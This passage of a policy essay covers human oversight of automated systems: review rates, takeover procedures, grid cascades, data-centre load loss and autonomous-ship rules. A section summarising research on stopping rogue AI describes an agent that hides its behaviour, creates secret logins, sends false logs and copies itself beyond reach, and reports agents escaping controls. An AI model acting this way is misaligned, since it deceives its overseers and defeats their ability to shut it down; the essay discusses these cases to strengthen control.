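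Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. They stop seven and let three through. If they also mistakenly reject 1% of the 9,990 correct actions, they block about 100 of those. Only seven of the roughly 107 rejections, or about 6.5%, are justified.

Even ignoring reviewers' pay, wrongly blocking 100 actions to prevent seven errors is worthwhile only if the average wrong action does more than about 14 times as much harm as the average wrongful rejection. That could easily be true of actions that might black out a district, but it is hardly ever true of heating adjustments in an office.

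Suppose the software improves until only one action in 10,000 is wrong. The reviewers then stop seven errors every ten days but still block 100 correct actions every day, so the number of correct actions blocked for each error stopped rises from 14 to about 143. Each reviewer sees a real error about once every eight working days. Given what Bainbridge says about attention, the catch rate will probably fall below 70%.

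The company could instead set rules to select actions for closer review, such as any action that affects a hospital or falls outside conditions its engineers have studied. Suppose the rules cover 200 actions a day, including eight of the original ten errors. With three minutes for each action, the reviewers catch 90% of those eight errors.

| | Review every action | Review selected actions |
|---|---|---|
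| Actions reviewed | 10,000 | 200 |
| Total review time | 56 hours | 10 hours |
| Wrong actions stopped | 7 of 10 | About 7 of 10 |
| Correct actions blocked | About 100 | About 2 |

Selective review gives the same protection with less than a fifth of the work, but only because the rules found eight of the ten errors. If they had found four, the reviewers would have stopped fewer than four. The company should also check a random sample of the other 9,800 actions, because otherwise it can't learn what its rules miss. A general approval rule such as the one in California's SB 833 would push agencies towards reviewing every action.

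### Rules set in advance or people on the spot

Some critics would go further and stop relying on case-by-case review. Santoro, a management professor who specialises in business ethics, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and is subject to the same biases and missing information as the system it corrects. Santoro would focus instead on design, with people choosing the objectives, trade-offs and absolute limits before the system starts and then monitoring the results for unintended effects.

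He disputes the common objection that people notice context that machines miss. His example is a security system looking for a suspicious white van. If police officers recognise such a van by its location, timing and unusual driving, he says, designers can build those cues into the model, which will then apply them consistently.

The 2003 blackout gives him considerable support. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) concludes that automatic under-voltage load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the voltage falls too low, would very probably have confined the outage to the Cleveland-Akron area. It would have acted whether or not anyone knew the alarms had frozen, and engineers could have chosen months earlier which districts would lose power.

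But the same report shows that a badly chosen rule can make overloads worse. Some protection relays disconnected overloaded lines, although the overloads were too brief for heat to damage the lines. Each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. NERC told owners to change the settings so that the relays would respond to real faults but not to load alone, even in an extreme emergency.

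Santoro's van also assumes that somebody knows the relevant cues beforehand, which nobody does in a novel event. Bainbridge observes that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so companies expect staff to fill the gaps. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that the variation in how people work, which engineers usually try to suppress, is an indispensable asset. Few of the standard remedies, including procedures and automation, would work without it.

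That is a good reason to keep capable people available, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. FirstEnergy's control-room operators faced a situation outside their experience and dismissed useful information they received by telephone from people who saw the situation differently. Their training was inadequate, according to the interim report's initial findings.

On balance, rules set in advance should handle the frequent and fast decisions, leaving staff free for the unfamiliar ones. Staff also need a regular chance to change the rules, since the person who keeps overriding a limit may be the first to learn that it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that designers may have to build guardrails into them before deployment.

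### A procedure for taking over

A takeover is the transfer of control from a machine to a person during operation. Suppose a grid company uses software to shift generation between power stations and relieve overloaded lines. The company needs a written procedure for taking that job back.

The procedure starts with a trigger, a condition that ends the software's authority. The company might choose the loss of two major lines when its engineers had studied the loss of only one, sensors that disagree, three blocked commands in ten minutes, or 30 seconds without a signal. As with the battery's limiter, a separate device should detect the trigger.

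Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If a battery keeps supplying more power to hold up a sagging voltage, the voltage looks normal until the battery reaches its limit, then drops suddenly. A trigger on the battery's power output, say at 70% of its range, gives staff a warning that a trigger on voltage would not.

At handover, one screen should show a few facts, including which commands the software has sent, which are still in progress, which limits are close and how many minutes remain. Then a named person says aloud, "I have control", and the software stops issuing commands. Without a definite moment of transfer, two parties may give contradictory commands, or each may assume the other is acting.

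The person taking over needs time to understand the situation, so a fallback has to keep the grid safe in the meantime, and it must not share the software's weaknesses. FirstEnergy's backup server failed after 13 minutes because the alarm program had moved onto it still stalled. The IT staff's restart did not bring the alarms back either, and the staff never checked with the control room. A repair should count as finished only when the person who uses the system confirms that it works.

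For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. When there is a little more time, people can carry out responses they have practised until they hardly need to think about them.

Staffing depends on how many takeovers could happen together. Suppose one control-room operator supervises eight automatic systems, and each needs a takeover once a month for 30 minutes. If the failures were independent, two takeovers would seldom overlap. But an ice storm could trigger five in the same half-hour, which would be two and a half hours of work for one person. The company should plan for such a storm by keeping extra people on call or by deciding in advance which systems can stay in fallback until someone is free.

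Drills show whether staff can supervise the automation and take over from it. Bainbridge suggests having staff control the process by hand briefly each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but staff need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so trainers should teach general strategies, using events known to them but not to the trainees. At least one drill a year should include an alarm system that fails silently.

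The company should time these drills and compare the results with the minutes available. In the earlier example, a line overloaded by 100 MW left five minutes to decide. Suppose ten crews practise that case, and eight decide within four minutes while two take seven. The average is at most 4.6 minutes, which is within the limit, but two of the ten crews would have decided too late. The company can retrain those crews, find a faster remedy or give the decision to the software. It should not use the average to record the procedure as safe. The World Economic Forum article similarly calls for regulation to require a demonstrated ability to override a system, beyond the presence of a reviewer.

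### Who may order a stop

A drill may also show that the person at the stop button isn't sure they are allowed to press it. Inside one company, a written rule can settle this, ideally by letting the person on duty stop the machine first and explain afterwards. Between companies, settling it takes regulation. In its 2004 report, NERC found that its own policies had let organisations interpret the authority of reliability coordinators and local grid companies differently. The operating instructions described earlier now give much clearer powers, but they exist to keep the grid reliable, and they are issued to companies on NERC's register.

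If an AI system running in somebody else's data centre were attacking utilities over the internet, a grid company could disconnect its own equipment from the network but could not switch off the AI. People often suggest cutting the data centre's electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly.

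The paper covers AI that has escaped the control of the company running it. It leaves out ordinary failures and deliberate misuse, where officials can order an owner to act. Colgan and colleagues list six responses in order of escalation and put power cuts last because they are the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the behaviour | Developer or deployer | The AI hides it, or nobody is watching closely |
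| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | It has logins nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
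| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Their main scenario is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new logins for itself and sends the firm false logs. The original model's developer has no operational control over the adapted version. Officials would probably have to respect legal obstacles in this case, though they might ignore them in a civilisation-wide emergency.

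If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route. A judge could order a data-centre operator to shut down, but obtaining the order takes time. Cutting grid power might then achieve little, because on-site backup kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The right building is also hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

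Colgan and colleagues admit that some agents may be able to move to other computers before anyone could detect them and issue an order. Pulling the plug is unlikely to work on those agents, so the earlier steps matter more than the legal power to pull it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced in Congress, would require technology companies to build a stop mechanism into their AI systems, according to *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article against the bill. A built-in switch could help with step 3, though it wouldn't work on copies whose users had removed it. It would also be another form of remote access, and someone who stole that access could stop every system that depended on the model. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop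 a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

Developers are meanwhile trying to take people out of the first few steps of a shutdown. OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). That makes sense when an agent acts faster than a person can respond. But a grid company that relies on a hosted model could lose it without warning, in the middle of a storm, because of something the model did for another customer. Its contract should specify who can stop the model and how the control room will be told, and its drills should cover a sudden loss of the model.

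## Governing behaviour that arises between separately owned systems

A grid company can rehearse the loss of every automatic system it runs and still face a failure that starts in equipment it has never seen. Engineers may later find that each device did what its settings required. This collective behaviour arises in three main ways: many devices share a threshold, controllers react to each other, or one disconnection causes the next.

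### How devices that work correctly can fail together

Suppose a large factory shuts down and leaves a grid with more generation than demand, so the frequency rises. Thousands of solar inverters are set to disconnect above the same frequency. Disconnecting a few would restore the balance, but they all read nearly the same frequency, so they all disconnect within about a second, and the small surplus becomes a large shortage. If they also share a rule for reconnecting, they may reconnect together and start the sequence again.

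Controllers can upset each other even if they share nothing but a measurement. Suppose several companies each run a battery that corrects imbalances on the same grid. Every battery measures the shortfall at the same moment, then changes its output by 80% of what it measured. With N batteries that each correct a fraction g of the imbalance, the result after one step is:

Next imbalance = present imbalance × (1 − N × g)

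| Batteries | Multiplier | Shortfall at the start and after each step (MW; a minus sign means a surplus) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 100, −60, 36, −22 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 100, −140, 196, −274 |

The swings grow whenever N × g is more than 2. Each company could test its battery alone and get an excellent result, but adding the third battery makes the system unstable. If each battery corrected only 30% of the shortfall, three would cut it to 10 MW in one step. No company has a reason to make that change unless somebody tells it how many others are connected. Real controllers are better than this, but delay and excessive combined response cause problems for them too.

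In a cascading failure, each disconnection adds load to the components that remain. Suppose four identical lines share 880 MW equally, and protection disconnects any line that carries more than 300 MW. If one line fails, the other three carry about 293 MW each and no more lines disconnect. If the lines had been sharing 960 MW, about 9% more, the remaining three would carry 320 MW each, and protection would soon disconnect them all.

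Europe had a real cascade of this kind on 4 November 2006. The German grid company E.ON Netz had switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. A line connecting its network to that of its neighbour RWE then came close to its limit. The two companies had different protection settings at their ends of that line, and E.ON's staff did not allow for the difference. To reduce the current, they changed the connections at a substation without simulating the result, but the current rose. The line disconnected, and within seconds the continental grid split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power, according to the final report by UCTE, then the association of the continental grid companies. Rising voltage can also cause a cascade, as in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, when it disconnected one generator after another.

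### Whether such accidents are normal

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He identified two dangerous properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the staff can't see. Tight coupling means that events follow one another quickly, with little slack between them. When a system has both, small failures will sometimes combine in an unforeseen way and spread before anyone understands them. By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent.

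He argues that extra safety devices can make things worse, because each one adds connections that may interact. He also argues that tight coupling calls for central command and fixed responses, while complexity calls for the opposite, people on the spot who are free to improvise.

Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable in their interactions. Grids have probably become more complex since then, as millions of programmable devices have joined them.

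In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents are failures of control, which happen when limits on a system's behaviour go unenforced, even if every component works. Complexity and coupling result from design decisions, so designers can reduce them. An analyst using her method starts with the outcomes to avoid, maps who controls what and what feedback they get, and then looks for commands that would be dangerous if given, omitted, mistimed or stopped too soon.

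Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, challenged Perrow's use of Three Mile Island as his main example. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. Hopkins concluded that the accident there was caused more by poor communication than by unforeseeable complexity.

Perrow's defenders can answer that investigators will always find the missing limit afterwards, when they know where to look. The disagreement is about whether anyone could have found the dangerous combination in time. Leveson's method needs someone who can see the whole system, and infrastructure with thousands of owners may have no such person. The method still works well for shared thresholds, because engineers can state the limit in a sentence, such as "no more than 3,000 MW may disconnect at one frequency", and check it against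 a list of settings. The method is less reassuring for interactions that nobody has thought to list, like the one between Amazon's address programs.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

From about 2005, German connection rules required solar inverters on low-voltage lines to disconnect as soon as the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. The rule made sense when there was little solar power. Grid companies wanted small generators off the grid during a disturbance, partly because a generator could keep power in a line that repair crews thought was dead.

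Subsidies then made solar panels popular, and by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25,000 MW of them. By a commonly cited estimate, about 9,000 MW of solar capacity had the 50.2 Hz setting. On a sunny day the grid could therefore lose up to three times the 3,000 MW that its fastest reserves covered. Frequency would have fallen from slightly too high to far too low, and automatic equipment might have begun cutting off customers. The grid seldom reaches 50.2 Hz, but in the 2006 split the north-eastern part briefly reached about 51.4 Hz, at around ten at night, when no solar panels were producing.

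A rule change solved the problem for new inverters. Since 2012, they have had to reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz, and disconnect only above 51.5 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, 9,000 MW of solar power would fall by 4%, or 360 MW, instead of dropping to zero.

The installed inverters were harder to deal with because they belonged to households, farms and small businesses, and most could not receive new settings remotely. In July 2012 the government issued an ordinance that made grid companies organise a retrofit. Electricians had to visit about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kW, starting with the largest, and finish by the end of 2014. They installed the gradual response where the inverter allowed it. They set the other inverters to disconnect at different grid frequencies, so that they would switch off in stages. The ordinance exempted smaller systems because each visit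 would have cost nearly as much and reduced the risk less.

Estimates of the total cost ranged from €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Half was added to grid charges and half to the surcharge that funded renewable energy, so electricity customers paid, including those without panels. Charging the panel owners would have been hard to justify, because they had followed the rule. The people who wrote the rule had set the dangerous threshold, but they paid only as electricity customers.

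The feared blackout never happened, so the evidence for the danger comes from calculations. The case is still a good example of the kind of control Leveson describes, because engineers found the problem and the government gave someone the duty and the money to fix it. A manufacturer could now make a similar change overnight through its cloud service, but doing so would carry the risks of remote updates described earlier.

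### Data centres that leave the grid together

In northern Virginia, the shared setting was on the demand side. A data centre's backup equipment monitors the incoming voltage and switches the servers to batteries and generators if the supply seems unreliable. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). Protective equipment disconnected the line and automatically reconnected it, because most faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so each reconnection caused another dip in voltage. The trade magazine POWER reports six successive faults and the almost simultaneous loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre load.

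Much of the backup equipment counted the dips. It typically tolerated one or two, but after a third within about a minute it switched to backup power and stayed there until somebody switched it back. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. That setting is reasonable for a single building, and so is automatic reconnection for a single line, but together they turned one broken part into the loss of a city's worth of demand. In *Data Center Load Loss*, another set of slides for NERC, Bauer (2025) suggests that grid companies account for such losses when they configure automatic reconnection.

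A sudden loss of demand raises the frequency, because generators are producing too much, and the voltage, because less power is flowing through the lines. According to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station but not for a simultaneous loss of load this large. Frequency reached only 60.047 Hz on a grid that runs at 60 Hz, so the event was a warning and did little harm.

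After publishing its *Incident Review* in January 2025, NERC asked grid companies how well they understood these customers. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load, and that models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. This does not mean that 77% would disconnect. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) reports that many companies also had no process for agreeing protection requirements with the other parties, and that many said they were waiting on another body, usually the regional grid operator.

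On 4 May 2026 NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at Level 3, its highest level. It set out seven actions on modelling, studies, commissioning and protection. One was to study, at least once a year, the stability of areas with computational load, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). Computational load is the regulators' term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar users.

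Recipients of the alert had to answer 33 questions by 3 August but faced no penalty for not taking the actions it called for, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC sent the alert to companies on its register, which did not include data centres. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that the guidance should reflect what data-centre equipment can do and should not single out one industry. The point about equipment is reasonable, because a server power supply that stays connected through a deep voltage dip may shut down or be damaged.

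On 16 July FERC made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory. It required NERC to file standards for computational loads, and criteria for registering the companies behind them, by 31 December 2026, and a work plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. POWER notes that FERC's order also relied on evidence from Texas, where NERC had reviewed 26 events. Cryptocurrency mines there could drop 17% to 95% of their consumption within milliseconds of a properly cleared fault.

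Six days after the order, Virginia had a larger event. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 states, and from Dominion, a Virginia utility.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | A conductor pulled loose from its sleeve, apparently after badly tightened bolts let it overheat. Protection disconnected the line, which reconnected at once and disconnected again |
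| 07:56:25 to 07:56:30 | Each end of the line reconnected and disconnected again |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power |
| 07:57:25 to 07:57:30 | Each end made a last attempt, after which the line stayed off |
| 07:57:40 | A further 1,099 MW moved to backup power |
| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors, which lower the voltage, came into service |

According to PJM, the first loss raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the second group to disconnect. A sensitivity shared by the data centres had started a small cascade. The timing also fits a rule that counts dips, though the preliminary findings are only that the data centres' response to voltage was the likely cause. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves. That was about 4% of the demand on its grid.

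The grid coped well. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes when the rules allowed 30, and the data centres returned within half an hour. All the grid's own protection worked as designed. But this event was two and a half times as large as the two earlier ones in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, which each removed about 1,500 MW. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said that data centres should not disconnect for a fault that protection has cleared normally. He compared them with early wind and solar inverters, whose settings had caused the same problem.

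In September, PJM (2026) proposed that large computational loads stay connected through normally cleared faults, which engineers call ride-through. Existing sites would get a transition plan. NERC's own standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft set the minimum at 60,000 volts.

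*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM's filing includes ride-through provisions that cite the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. NERC's first phase covers connection requirements and modelling data, and Wharton does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. If FERC approves all the proposals, planners will know more about why data centres disconnect before any national standard requires data centres to stay connected during disturbances.

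Hopkins' criticism of Perrow applies fairly well here. The 2024 event surprised grid operators and may well count as an interaction that nobody foresaw. By July 2026, NERC's explanation had been public for 18 months, but no one had yet used the authority to make existing data centres change their settings.

### RAND's simulated grid

These cases involve fixed rules. Learned controllers might interact in less obvious ways, and RAND's simulations are among the few attempts to measure this. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts a mathematical game in which some companies generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Each company gains from its own choices, but all of them lose if supply and demand don't match. At each step, a randomly chosen company changes its output or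 demand, usually taking the option that benefits it most but occasionally taking a poor one.

Tapia and colleagues then gave some companies an advantage that stood for AI. They tried four advantages one at a time:

- considering every possible option instead of only those close to the present one
- getting more turns
- losing the communication link half as often
- choosing the best option more reliably

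They gave each advantage to one, three, six, ten and then twelve companies of each type, and also tried giving it to only one type. They ran each arrangement 50 times for 1,000 steps, making about 1,400 runs in total.

Only the wider choice of options caused the decline. With one or three such companies of each type, the system's total score climbed to a good level and stayed there. With more of them, a growing number of runs fell towards a score of about −4.5 million, compared with a best value near zero, and few of those runs recovered. The scores have no physical unit, so they cannot be converted into megawatts or blackouts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the system was still stable with six companies of each type.

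A company that can choose any option will occasionally make a large, bad move. Companies limited to small steps can't compensate quickly enough, and others with a wide choice may make further bad moves. When every company was limited to options near its present position, the runs settled at a score of around −970,000, which was worse than the best runs but well above the bad state. The battery limiter described earlier applied the same idea by allowing output to change by only 2 MW per second.

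The evidence for a danger specific to AI is weak. The simulations involved no machine learning. The "AI" companies used the original game's rule, which let every player consider every option, and Tapia and colleagues created the "non-AI" companies by restricting that choice. The original game also sometimes fell into the bad state. The result is therefore better read as a warning about large, uncoordinated moves, whether or not AI makes them. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, the team could not fully reproduce the earlier study on which the model was based, and the working paper has not had formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues call their findings suggestive.

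### Comparing the remedies

The available remedies work at different speeds, and each reaches a different party.

| Remedy | Works best against | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common technical settings | Devices that disconnect together in a disturbance | Authors of connection rules, manufacturers | Slow to change once people have installed the devices |
| Random delays | Devices that respond to the same clock or price | Manufacturers | Useless when the grid needs a fast response |
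| Licences for load control | One firm switching many customers' devices | Energy regulator | Firms below the threshold can still act alike |
| Registration | Large sites outside the existing rules | Reliability regulator | Brings duties only once standards exist |
| Trading halts | Software that reacts to other software's prices | Market operator | Physical supply and demand do not pause |

Common settings are the most direct remedy, and probably the only one for events that last less than a second. But making all settings identical caused Germany's problem. A good rule sets a minimum disturbance that every device must withstand, and requires devices to respond gradually or at different points beyond it.

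Random delays suit jobs that can wait. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 cover most new home and workplace chargers in Great Britain. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The regulations also give chargers a preset schedule that avoids weekday peaks. Without the random delay, that schedule would tend to make many chargers start in the same minute.

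Suppose a million 7 kW chargers all start at midnight. They add 7,000 MW at once, and the frequency of the grid in the earlier example of the lost power station would begin to fall by about 1.5 Hz per second. If their starts are spread evenly over 600 seconds, they add only 7,000 ÷ 600, or about 12 MW per second. With so many chargers, random starts over the same period are almost as smooth as even ones, with about 1,667 chargers starting in a typical second, give or take 41.

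The delay does not reduce total demand. Generation still has to rise by 700 MW a minute, which would take 35 power stations that can each add 20 MW a minute. The regulations also require chargers to be able to accept a longer maximum delay of 1,800 seconds, which would cut the number of stations needed to about 12. Owners can override the delay, and it does not apply when a charger is providing a fast balancing service.

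Licensing applies to the firm that sends the command. Under the Energy Act 2023, British ministers can make load control a licensed activity, and the government has since been designing a licence that Ofgem would administer. A cybersecurity bill the government introduced in November 2025 would also place duties on firms able to control 300 MW or more of customers' smart appliances, which is about 43,000 chargers at full power. Regulating load controllers has an advantage over regulating owners, because a controller can see all its devices and change them at once. But ten firms that each control 200 MW, and so fall below the threshold, could buy the same price forecast and switch their devices at the same moment.

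NERC's draft registration rules have a similar gap. They separate the owner of a computational load site from its operator, as the existing register does for power stations, but they exempt sites below 50 MW. Ten separate 45 MW sites with the same backup setting could take 450 MW of load off the grid at once, and none of them would have to register. The limit keeps the number of registered companies manageable, so the local utility has to cover smaller sites through its connection agreements.

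Financial markets use a different remedy, which is to pause trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to the American regulators' joint report, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. All American share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, except late in the day. The pause gives people time to check whether a price reflects news or only other traders' software.

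A trading halt can also cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced halts that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market early after a 7% fall, and suspended them within four trading days. Many observers thought that investors were reacting to the same thresholds and hurrying to sell before trading stopped.

A power market operator could freeze the orders of price-following software for 15 minutes while conventional controllers kept supply and demand matched. It could not hold every battery at its present output, because some would run empty. Checks on individual trading firms don't replace such a pause. FERC's enforcement staff recommended in November 2026 that energy traders routinely test AI-generated strategies against past data, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). These tests can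 expose manipulation, but past prices won't show how rivals' software will react to a new strategy.

### A test before connection

A planner can look for collective behaviour before a new site or product joins the grid. The test treats everything that shares a setting, supplier or signal as one large machine:

1. Group the devices that would respond alike, including those already connected, and add up their power.
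2. Apply the same disturbance to the whole group. Try a deep voltage dip, several dips within a minute, high and low frequency, a sudden price change, a lost internet connection and a faulty update.
3. Compare the largest sudden change with what the grid can absorb. Check voltage as well as frequency.
4. Feed the result back into the model and see whether it makes another group act. Repeat until nothing more changes.
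5. Increase the number of devices until the grid fails. This gives the maximum that may connect with that setting.
6. After connection, compare the model with recordings of small disturbances, and correct the model when they differ.

The first two steps would have revealed much about the risk in Virginia. Dominion's figures in Wharton's slides give peak loads of 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW for the two data centre clusters in northern Virginia. If every site responded to dips in the same way, one badly placed fault could remove up to about 6,400 MW. This is an upper limit because the two clusters don't peak at the same time and some sites have different settings. The July 2026 event removed about 60% of that amount.

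The fifth step raises a question of fairness. ERCOT's planners estimate that the Texas grid can safely lose about 2,600 MW of load at once. Suppose sites totalling 2,500 MW already share a sensitive setting and a developer applies to connect another 200 MW. The new site would push the total over the limit, although earlier customers created most of the risk. The planner can require better equipment only at the new site, which is quick, or make the old sites change as well, which would reduce the risk much further. Germany acted on both new and old sites and spread the cost of changing the old ones across all customers.

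Whoever runs the test needs the settings, a model of the grid, and the authority to refuse a connection or require a change. Different parties usually hold these.

| Equipment | Who knows the settings | Who can model the effect | Who can require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | Site owner and supplier of the backup equipment | Transmission planner and planning coordinator | Utility, through its connection requirements; FERC and NERC once standards apply |
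| Household inverters and batteries | Manufacturer | Distribution company together with the transmission operator | Authors of connection rules for new devices; often nobody for old ones without a new law |
| Chargers under remote control | Load controller and manufacturer | Grid operator | In Britain, the product regulator for new chargers; Ofgem once licensing applies |
| Automated trading and dispatch | Trading firm | Market operator | Market operator and energy regulator |

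For large sites in North America, the planning coordinator is the natural choice to run the test. It already checks how remedial action schemes interact, and NERC's new standards would let it demand the ride-through data it now lacks. It should test sites in groups, because 20 sites could each pass a separate connection study without their combined effect being detected. The rules that regional grid operators filed in 2026 set out different ways of studying large loads (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026), so coordinators on both sides of a regional border would need to exchange results.

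For AI in grid operations, RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report their use of AI. It also recommends that regulators create sandboxes where companies can test applications before using them on the grid. A sandbox would need to run several companies' controllers at once, or it would miss the interactions that a single company cannot test by itself.

Household devices are the hardest case in the United States. The manufacturer knows how many it has sold and with which settings, but the utility that could model them may know only the addresses where someone applied to connect one. A state regulator could start by requiring manufacturers to report how many devices use each setting in each utility's area, and their combined power. That would be enough for the first three steps without requiring anyone to hand over software.

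## Naming who is in charge of automated ships, trucks and terminals

Unlike household inverters, ships and trucks move between jurisdictions. A ship may fly one country's flag, take commands from a control centre in another and sail through the waters of a third. A truck can cross several American states in a day, each with its own traffic law.

Freight also differs from a grid in staffing, since one remote worker may look after several vehicles at once. Unlike a grid, a vehicle in trouble can stop. A truck can stop safely in a rest area but not in a motorway lane at night. A ship can wait at anchor in a quiet bay, but if it stops its engines in a narrow channel, it drifts with the wind and current. Whoever is in charge therefore has to decide whether and where a vehicle stops.

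There are two main legal approaches to designating who is in charge of an automated system. Shipping law designates a person, the ship's master (captain), while Britain's new road law designates companies.

### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for ships that software or people ashore can operate. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).

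The code is not mandatory and binds a ship only if its flag state, the country that registers it, chooses to apply it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reported that a binding version could come as early as 2028, but IMO plans to be drafting it that year. Few ships sail without a crew so far, so there is some time to learn.

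The code classifies each function of a ship, such as avoiding collisions, instead of giving the whole ship a level of autonomy. A function may be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, which gives four modes of operation.

| | People on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Software steers, and the master on the ship can take over | Software steers, and a master ashore can take over |
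| Remotely operated | Someone ashore steers, and the master is on the ship | Someone ashore steers under a master ashore |

A ship may change modes during a voyage, for example from a crew in harbour to software at sea. Its documents must list who or what performs each function in each mode, who supervises it and where they are. The flag state checks this list, which is similar to the control map described earlier, before issuing a certificate.

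Every ship needs a human master in every mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The navigation software cannot use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The means of overriding the software must be simple, immediate and independent of it.

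Ships must help people in distress, and under the code, a crewless ship should be able to shelter those it rescues and let them talk to the centre ashore. After a rescue, the ship has people on board but no master, and the code's rule about people on board makes no exception for this.

Crew and remote operators must also "always be able and prepared to take over". The attention research described earlier suggests that few people can stay this ready through a quiet watch. The code calls for duties that keep people attentive but leaves companies to work out what those duties are.

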